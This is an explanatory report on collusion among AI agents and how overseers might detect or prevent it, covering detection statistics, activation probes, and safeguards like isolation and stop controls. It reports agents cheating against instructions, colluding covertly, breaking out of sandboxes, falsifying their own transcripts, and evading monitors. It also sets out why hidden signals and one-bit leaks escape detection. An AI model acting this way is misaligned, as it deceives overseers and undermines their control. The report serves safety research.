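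Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among agents that were allowed to communicate. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every accepted solution. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

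According to the paper's account, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 472*, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Other agents saw its accepted solutions in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get solutions to the remaining 34 problems accepted.

The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

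| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw despite the instructions | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected or reported it | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

Much of this cheating needed no joint plan, because an agent only had to see that a trick worked and that nobody had punished it. Some agents concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others were still working on honest proofs while cheaters claimed problems, so they gave in and cheated too. Private messages later helped the method spread, but blocking them would still have left the library available, which the researchers had set up so that agents could learn from each other.

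Far more of the DeepMind agents objected than in the Hugging Face case, where no agent in the transcripts alerted a person. Several differences could explain this. The DeepMind agents ran on a different model, had explicit instructions not to cheat, and had a channel for reporting problems. They also competed for the same problems, so an honest agent lost something whenever another cheated. At OpenAI, a general method of cheating could have helped every agent that was stuck. This fits the earlier argument that systems are more likely to inform on each other when their interests conflict. But the DeepMind result came from a single run, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not to test whether agents would cheat. They therefore can't tell which of these differences explains the result.

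The agents that objected filed bug reports, suggested fixes to the checking program and asked the organisers to cancel the false solutions. One stopped working in protest. None of this ended the cheating, because the agents could not remove a false proof and nobody was reading the reports as they came in.

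## Can overseers detect coordination that the messages do not show?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they were doing, so an overseer only had to read it. Some of the models tested by Dineen and colleagues coordinated through ordinary-looking messages, and agents can also coordinate without any messages. In these cases, the overseer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as small changes in wording, results that favour some agents over others, or patterns in the models' internal states. All of these can have innocent causes, so detection becomes a statistical problem.

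### A test between two hypotheses

The overseer has to decide whether any group of AI systems is colluding. It can err by flagging an innocent group (a false alarm) or by clearing a guilty one (a miss). Most detectors score each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more guilty groups but also flags more innocent ones.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every guilty case if overseers tolerate few false alarms. Suppose 10% of innocent cases score above all the guilty cases, and the other 90% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.9, but an overseer who tolerates only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above every guilty case and so catches none.

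The overseer also doesn't know which agents to suspect. A team of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and more than a million for 20. With that many groups, some will look suspicious by chance.

If the overseer knew exactly how suspicion scores were distributed for honest and colluding agents, the best test would compare how likely the observed scores are with and without collusion. When the overseer doesn't know which agents might be colluding, the best test depends on how many collude and how much each one stands out. Suppose 20 agents each get a score. Honest scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table shows how often two simple tests would catch two different groups of colluding agents.

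| Colluding group | Test using the highest score | Test using the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, each scoring 4 points higher | 99% | 56% |
| 15 agents, each scoring 1 point higher | 43% | 96% |

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) know of no test that is best against every possible group and think that none is likely to exist.

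### How much can the text reveal?

Even an ideal reader can only detect a signal if it changes the messages. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this change by relative entropy. If p(x) is the probability of message x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability when the agents are signalling, then

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they diverge. It limits every possible detector:

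1. A detector flags some set of messages, A. Its false-alarm rate is p(A) and its miss rate is 1 − q(A).
2. The two rates add up to 1 − (q(A) − p(A)).
3. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that q(A) − p(A) is never more than √(D/2), whatever set the detector flags.
4. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − √(D/2).

For comparison, a detector that ignores the messages and flags cases at random has error rates that add up to 1.

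Suppose an agent ends half its ordinary messages with "thanks", and signalling raises this to 60% without changing anything else. D is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02, so the error rates for a single message add up to at least 0.9. Flagging every message that ends with "thanks" reaches this limit, with 50% false alarms and 40% misses.

Longer records help because D adds up over independent messages. Over 100 messages, D is about 2 and the bound falls to zero, so a perfect detector is no longer ruled out, though it isn't guaranteed. An overseer who flags any agent with at least 56 thanks in 100 messages still has a false alarm rate of about 14% and a miss rate of about 18%. With 1,000 messages and a threshold of 551, both rates fall below 0.1%.

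This calculation overstates what an overseer could detect, because it assumes that the overseer knows the agent's normal habits and which habit to count. It also assumes that the agent signals all the time. If only one message in the record carries a signal, the total D stays at 0.02 or less no matter how long the record is, and the error rates still add up to at least 0.9.

A long record also does not help overseers detect coordination if D is zero. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains that cryptographers have proved that undetectable exchange is possible under assumptions such as a shared secret key or enough natural variation in the messages.

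### Can a single bit do serious harm?

An overseer who can't find a hidden channel can still try to limit how much it carries. Lampson recommended this for covert channels that engineers couldn't remove. Schroeder de Witt argues that the remedy loses much of its value when the communicating programs are strategic, meaning that they choose what to send according to its effects. He adapts one of Lampson's own examples:

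1. A customer gives confidential data to a service, which sends its owner a bill. The customer can check only that the amount is plausible, so the exact amount could carry some of the data.
2. The customer can calculate the most information that the bill could carry, which limits the leak.
3. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of the data, but a strategic agent does.
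4. If the service and the owner both recognise which fact is the most damaging, the bill doesn't have to identify it. It only has to carry the answer.
5. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan, takes one bit.

For example, suppose a medical record contains 8,000 bits, one of which shows whether the patient has a certain disease, and the channel can leak only one bit. A program that leaks a random bit exposes the diagnosis once in 8,000 times, while a strategic agent that leaks the same amount of information exposes it every time.

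Schroeder de Witt accepts that a limit on information still limits harm when the sender isn't strategic, when the two sides don't share enough background to settle on the same harmful fact, or when the limit is lower than the information in that fact. That limit may have to be very low. If 1% of patients have a disease, whether a patient has it is only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Some useful outputs can't meet such a limit. A code reviewer that can only approve or reject a change sends up to one bit each time, and restricting it to less would make it less useful.

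The argument rightly warns against assuming that a small leak does little harm, but it doesn't show that every one-bit channel is dangerous. One bit can only help the receiver choose between actions it could already take. If people can undo all of those actions, the harm stays limited. The sender and receiver also need to agree on what the bit means, as with Lewis's lanterns, or the receiver may act on the opposite message.

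Schroeder de Witt, who ran no experiments himself, cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that this depends on repeated contact and shared materials. The earlier experiment with GPT-4o's invented vocabularies is consistent with these findings.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that security researchers already have methods for weighing leaks by the damage they do. But he argues that in these methods an analyst specifies in advance which facts are harmful, whereas strategic agents can choose a fact themselves. An analyst could calculate the worst case over many possible facts, but would still miss any that nobody had considered.

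He also expects more capable AI to help the agents more than the overseers, because overseers would mostly use it to improve monitoring. This argument is less convincing, because overseers could also use more capable AI to check the agents' work directly. Faulty code would still fail a good test even if one reviewer had secretly passed another one bit of information.

### Looking for collusion in the results

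Overseers might be able to detect collusion from its effects even when the messages don't show it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing whether some agents in a team do well at the others' expense. The researchers gave teams of agents shared tasks scored by an exact formula. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divided up a list of jobs. The others involved scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

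The method relies on regret, the score lost compared with a better choice. The team's regret is the difference between its score and the best possible score, or the score of a similar team without collusion. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspects each lost 1 point and four other agents lost 2, 3, 3 and 4, the averages are 1 and 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.

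The main experiment used 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. In one condition, they didn't instruct the pair to collude, and in another, they told the pair to maximise their joint reward. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change after adding the private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
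|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because about half would show a rise by chance even if the channel had no effect. Without the instruction, the private channel reliably changed what the agents said, raising the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It did not reliably change what they achieved. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, but the interval, from −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero.

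GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. It had shown a large effect, so Nakamura and colleagues tested it again with 50 paired runs instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after seeing its first results.

Models with higher collusion ratings didn't tend to have a higher coalition advantage. Some agents discussed a plan but didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who checks only messages could therefore flag harmless talk, but checking only results could miss a plan that has failed so far.

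The rating may also count some useful teamwork as collusion. In one example, an agent in a pair without the instruction told its partner which job it was taking and suggested they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. When told to sabotage the team, pairs that included this agent could do much more damage than pairs that ran only ordinary departments. An overseer with limited time might therefore start with the agents that control what others need.

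In 40 paired runs, GPT-5.4-mini agents were told to collude, and a monitor that could read their private channel posted any suspicious messages on the team's public board. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4. The method helps when a channel would otherwise go unwatched, but it does not address signals that a monitor cannot detect.

The method would be harder to use on a real team because it assumes the overseer already knows which agents to suspect. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and one of them will have the lowest regret even if nobody colludes. The method also needs a score that measures what people want. If the score counts approved changes, two reviewers who approve each other's faulty code will score highly.

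### Looking inside the models

Researchers can use an activation probe to look for collusion that hasn't yet affected the results. A probe is simpler than the tools that translate internal activity into text, because it only tests for one thing. Researchers record the numbers that make up a model's internal state as it finishes a message, multiply each by a learned weight, and add them up to get a score. Training sets the weights so that colluding agents tend to score higher than honest ones.

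Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes work outside the situations that researchers trained them on. It has three parts:

- **CORE:** Four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two agents have instructions to steer the vote secretly and a private channel for planning. The 50 scenarios cover fields such as medicine, finance and the law.
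- **TRANSFER:** The agents do six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing, and two of them have instructions to sabotage or slant the result. There are 72 runs.
- **STEGO:** Four agents play blackjack. In half of the 40 runs, one of them counts cards and secretly passes the count to a partner through ordinary table talk.

The researchers trained the probes only on CORE and then applied them to the other two parts. They tried five ways of combining the agents' internal states or scores into one team score. One takes the highest individual score, another compares the top two scores with the bottom two, and a third measures how similar the agents' internal states are. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

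| Model | CORE | TRANSFER | STEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method detected the card-counting signals almost perfectly, though they are much harder to detect from text. Even when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet examples of collusion from CORE, it caught only 11 of the 20 blackjack runs that involved collusion.

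However, the best method varied. For GPT-OSS-20B on STEGO, comparing internal states scored 0.99, while comparing the top and bottom scores gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A real overseer has to choose a method without knowing which runs involve coordination.

The results are also weaker at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method on TRANSFER caught only 38% of guilty runs. On STEGO, one method caught every guilty run without a false alarm, but there were only 20 innocent runs. A detector that wrongly flags 14% of innocent runs on average would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

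Larger teams made detection harder on TRANSFER, though not on STEGO. When Rose and colleagues increased the team from four Qwen agents to eight, the best AUROC on TRANSFER fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

All of these agents had instructions to collude. To test for collusion that nobody had requested, the researchers used an environment developed by Shi and colleagues, which closely resembles the team of code reviewers in the opening scenario. Two agents have to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. Sometimes they accept it anyway. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. An agent mentioned the coordination in only 2 of those 229 rounds when explaining its verdict or reflecting on the round.

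The probes did much worse here. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, the next best had 0.64, and the other three were close to 0.5. It isn't clear that all 229 rounds were collusion. The researchers counted a round as collusion if at least one agent had colluded, and they say that more work is needed to tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. An agent that carelessly approves work it can't check has no coordination to mention, and a collusion probe may have nothing to find.

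### Do probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In the main NARCBench experiments, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but declined to follow it.

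Researchers ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B. Some agents colluded and others declined to. Those that declined had the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to go along. A probe trained with the NARCBench method failed to distinguish the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.46 (0.5 is chance). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector designed to detect unusual internal states. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that had declined.

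Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe of their own, whose innocent examples included agents that had declined. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But it might have been detecting the note about declining, so they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the models' input and recomputed the internal states for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

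They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt, which told them about the plan and let them decide whether to join. This probe therefore couldn't use differences in the prompt to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused.

| AUROC for | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and agents that declined, full input | 1.00 | 0.93 |
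| The same agents, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: those that joined and those that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The internal states therefore contain some information about the agent's decision, but less than the original scores suggested. Part of the drop may have occurred because the inputs without the instruction were unlike those the probes were trained on. The drop was also smaller in other tests, where the first kind of probe, without the instruction, still reached 0.75 on code review with the same model and about 0.77 and 0.80 on committees of two other models.

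Another comparison avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In some runs, the agents had instructions to collude but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target option. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the first probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the agents colluded.

A probe that detects instructions could still be useful if an attacker had secretly added an instruction to an agent's input. But if agents learn to collude during training, as in the opening scenario, there is no instruction to detect.

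Mohsin and Rahman came closest to that case by training a collusive goal into a model's weights. They fine-tuned one model on replies from colluding agents, with the instruction to collude removed, and another on replies from honest agents. In a pilot, agents with the collusive goal voted for the target option 96% of the time, while the honest ones never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, even though neither group's prompts mentioned collusion.

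This is encouraging for overseers, but the probe may have detected a trace of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal. Its false alarm rate also rose. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms in the earlier tests, it flagged every guilty run but also 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms on the same runs but caught only 14% of the guilty ones.

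Both studies also mostly tested agents that weren't trying to hide from a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that a monitor was examining their internal states, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the detection threshold recovered much of the loss, but the researchers didn't test agents trained to evade the monitor.

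### How many alarms would be real?

An overseer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, and this depends on how common collusion is. The best version of the free-choice probe caught 45% of committee attempts at 1% false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 episodes is an attempt to collude. In 100,000 episodes:

- There are 100 attempts, and the probe catches 45.
- There are 99,900 innocent episodes, and the probe flags 999.
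- There are 1,044 alarms in total, of which 45, or about 4%, are real.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than catching more attempts. Even if the probe caught all 100 attempts, only 9% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe caught 24% of attempts, and about 19% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 45% of attempts, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.045%, or one in 2,200 innocent episodes, for half its alarms to be real.

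A detector can save people a lot of work even if most of its flags are false alarms. A random sample of 1,044 episodes would include about one attempt on average, while the 1,044 flagged episodes would include 45.

Repeated collusion is also easier to detect than a single attempt. Suppose one team in 1,000 colludes in every episode, and the overseer investigates any team with at least three alarms in ten episodes. If the probe's errors are independent, the overseer will investigate 90% of the colluding teams and about one in 9,000 of the others. About 89% of the teams investigated will be colluding.

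Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence of collusion without deciding in advance how many episodes to examine. The overseer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by a number that is larger when the episode looks more suspicious. The overseer chooses these numbers so that, if nobody colludes, they average at most 1, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The chance that an innocent team's score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so the overseer can check the score after every episode and raise the alarm if it reaches 100. Rose and colleagues haven't yet tested this method on a large scale.

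Both calculations can fail if the same innocent habit repeatedly sets off the probe. The free-choice probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private. A team that always works this way could trigger repeated false alarms, and the overseer would become more confident in the same mistake. Changes in the task or the wording of the prompts can also raise the false-alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their other probe from committees to code review, or from code review to committees, a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms allowed between 2.5% and 4%.

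Someone then has to decide whether a flagged team colluded, and the record may not contain enough evidence to tell. In 57% of the collusion attempts on Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round to estimate how much a reader could learn from the arguments alone. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 5% of all attempts and none of those in which the colluders had kept quiet.

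## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

Since a record may not show whether agents colluded, overseers also need ways to make collusion difficult or harmless. Hidden coordination requires contact, shared meaning, a reason to cooperate, a lack of observation and an effect that matters, so a safeguard only has to remove one of these conditions. OpenAI introduced many of the measures described here after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents mostly wrote to each other in readable English, so there is little direct evidence of how well these measures would work against hidden signals.

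### Keeping agents apart

OpenAI had already tried to prevent contact between the ExploitGym agents by running each one in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what a program can reach. But all the sandboxes got their software from the same internal server. According to Wijk and colleagues, that server doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see others downloading software before any agent had written a message. The minimal permissions needed to install software also let agents leave messages.

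An engineer who wants to separate agents has to find everything they share, and Lampson doubted that anyone could. Giving each agent its own copy of a shared service would close the most obvious routes for hidden signals, but it would take more computing power and maintenance.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's new approach for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It doesn't yet rely on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, to prevent harm by itself. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers of isolation. The first is the sandbox, the second is a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and the third is a boundary that cuts the whole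 group of computers off from the internet. The company's most advanced models now train without live internet access.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists "communicating across isolated tasks" among their findings, so models can sometimes communicate even when developers have deliberately tried to prevent it.

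In August, OpenAI said that isolation had required substantial engineering effort and delayed its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

Isolation also ends when a model moves to the second stage, where staff use it for real work and give it access to the internet and the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure. Agents that help build a successor need much of this access, so isolation offers the least protection in the part of the scenario where the stakes are highest. Some tasks also require agents to communicate with each other. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem.

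Even perfect isolation wouldn't stop copies of a model from independently making the same choice, or stop a trait from passing to a successor through training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Stopping agents quickly

A developer can limit the effect of a plan by stopping the agents before they finish it. OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so it can stop a job even if the researcher hasn't written a stop function into their own program. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the output of the most advanced models stops too.

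The September case shows that giving the order to stop a job can take much longer than carrying it out. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it. That is more than 250 times the 35 seconds. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Automating a response to hidden coordination would be harder because no single event marks its beginning.

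Stopping the agents also leaves their work in place. In July, agents running on another model used material that earlier agents had left on the server. If a plan relies on altering a successor model's training data, overseers have to find the affected data and may have to discard the successor. After the July break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible for most of the activity.

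### Limiting what agents can say

Agents that work together need to communicate, but a developer can restrict what they send. Suppose an agent that reviews code can send only a form with a verdict (approve or reject), one of four severity levels and one of 1,000 file names. The form has 2 × 4 × 1,000 = 8,000 possible contents, so it carries at most about 13 bits. A free comment of 200 tokens could carry up to about 3,300 bits, at the earlier figure of 16.6 bits per token. Limiting the reviewer to 20 forms a day would cap the daily total at about 260 bits.

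A form also gives overseers fewer things to check. They can count how often a reviewer chooses each option, whereas free text has many more features that might carry a signal.

A reviewer can't explain a subtle fault by choosing from a menu, so the team may repair it badly or not at all. Schroeder de Witt argues that a single well-chosen bit can still do harm, and a form doesn't rule that out. A form also restricts only the channel it applies to. When agents rebuilt their message board in July, they used a server feature that wasn't meant for messages.

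Strict limits on length could make messages harder to read if agents can still choose their own words. Pressure to be brief was one of the three conditions under which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents developed a new language, and GPT-4o often coined words when it could use only one word to describe a flag. Restricting agents to a fixed menu of messages avoids this problem better than limiting the length of free text.

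A developer could instead let agents write freely but commit to keeping their exchanges in ordinary human language, without invented notations or internal states. People could then read every message, but the messages could still contain signals they can't detect. The agents would also lose some of the speed that Khare gained by having models pass caches instead of text. That loss may grow as engineers improve these methods, and a company that kept its commitment while its rivals didn't would be at a disadvantage.

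In a related practice, OpenAI evaluates how easy single models are to monitor, during training and before release. It gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Written reasoning helps overseers only as long as it reflects what the model is actually doing.

### Changing what agents gain

Using different models in different roles follows Drexler's advice to make systems less alike. A developer might have one company's model write code and another's review it, so that the reviewer is less likely to share the writer's habits or private signals. This requires showing unreleased code to a rival's model, and the best available reviewer may be less capable than the writer.

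The evidence that mixing models prevents coordination is limited. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents still coordinated when one was larger than the other, but mixing patient and short-sighted agents weakened their coordination. In July, agents on GPT-5.6 Sol joined those on the research model. They reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Both models came from OpenAI, so we can learn little from this about models from different companies. But it shows that agents on different models can cooperate when they are looking for the same information.

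Another proposal is to reward each agent for its own work instead of the group's success. That removes one reason to cover for another agent, but agents can still have other reasons to cooperate. The July agents had separate tasks and scores and still cooperated, because one way of cheating could help them all. In the repeated code-review game, each agent is also rewarded individually, but being lenient still increases its reward.

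A developer may have to make the agents' interests conflict, for example by rewarding a reviewer for each confirmed fault. But the reviewer then has a reason to report trivial faults or to withhold help until after the review. The developer also needs an independent way to confirm the faults, because otherwise two reviewers could trade false reports.

OpenAI is also trying to remove the motive for cheating. It is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the July agents had been willing to give up on impossible tasks, they would have had little need for each other's help. OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when other agents are persuasive.

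An agent's instructions and the software around it can also make a large difference. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise the company's infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. The test measured attempted break-ins, so it doesn't show that hidden cooperation would fall by as much.

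### Making one agent responsible

In July, some agents that considered telling a person decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of neglect in teams that had no instructions to collude and no conflicting goals.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, at best half of the cases.

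Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

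More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, teams built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing its members individually, or by testing the team on a different task.

The researchers then tried to improve the teams. In the most successful arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The table shows estimated results for the sepsis task across models. Its last column shows how much of each gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

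| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

These figures suggest that the ordinary teams did worse mainly because nobody took responsibility for the whole system. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

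The gains are more certain than the explanation for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it, and it had access to each run's outcome. Requiring a quotation for each positive judgement reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Combining the document and the lead still worked best in that task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind a single agent.

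A safety lead, an agent whose job is to object and to tell a person, could prevent some of what happened in July. It offers much less protection against deliberate collusion. The leads in this study ran on the same model as their teammates, so whatever caused the others to collude could also affect the lead. If it did, a lead that could change every file would be especially useful to the colluding agents. Using a different model as the lead would reduce this risk, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test mixed teams.

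### Keeping records and acting on alarms

The July agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts, so overseers need a separate system to record what agents do, one that agents can't reach or alter. Records kept by someone else provide a further check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Complete records take up storage and may contain confidential material. They also don't reveal what an undetectable signal means, but overseers can re-examine them when better tools are available.

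An agent identifier is a label that connects an action to a particular agent and the organisation running it. Identifiers would have helped in both of the OpenAI cases. OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents had breached Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many agents posted on the German wiki. To be reliable, the label has to come from the system that runs the agent, because an agent could invent a label or use another agent's. An agent that finds an unmonitored route to the internet may also act there without its label. Overseers can use an identifier to learn which agent acted, but not whether two agents had an arrangement.

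Someone also has to read the records. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that uses, in sequence, activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a human response. OpenAI now monitors all use of its most advanced models inside the company, including work outside the sandboxes.

OpenAI has also given its staff clearer instructions. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Other rules cover when to pass on a concern, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI introduced these rules because it had missed warnings from as early as late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. The September job ran for about five times the 30-minute limit, though OpenAI may not have classed that alert as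 most severe.

False alarms make such a rule time-consuming. Spending half an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 false alarms in the previous section's example would take staff 500 hours. Automated reviewers can reduce that work, but reviewers that run on the same model as the agents they check may share those agents' blind spots or have an incentive to conceal the agents' behavior.

### Investigating what went wrong

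An alarm can stop one incident without revealing why the agents behaved as they did. On 28 July, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to track all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading these investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR's survey of agents used inside four companies, published in May, had documented 44 incidents.

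METR's questions include whether instances of a model colluded, whether they tried to deceive people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. To answer these questions, they need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They could also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

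This last test would be especially useful for investigating collusion. If agents stopped contacting each other after training without the teamwork exercises, that would support OpenAI's explanation that the habit grew out of those exercises. But retraining a large model is expensive, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. By then, the company may have begun training the next model. Wijk and colleagues' investigation was brief, and they couldn't run the research model, so it fell well short of this standard.

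*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where reports of near misses as well as accidents help investigators find causes and patterns. An unauthorised message board that has done no damage would count as a near miss. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the power to investigate an incident's causes and require all relevant AI companies to improve their security. That proposal covers only threats to national security, so it would miss many smaller cases.

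### What the rules require

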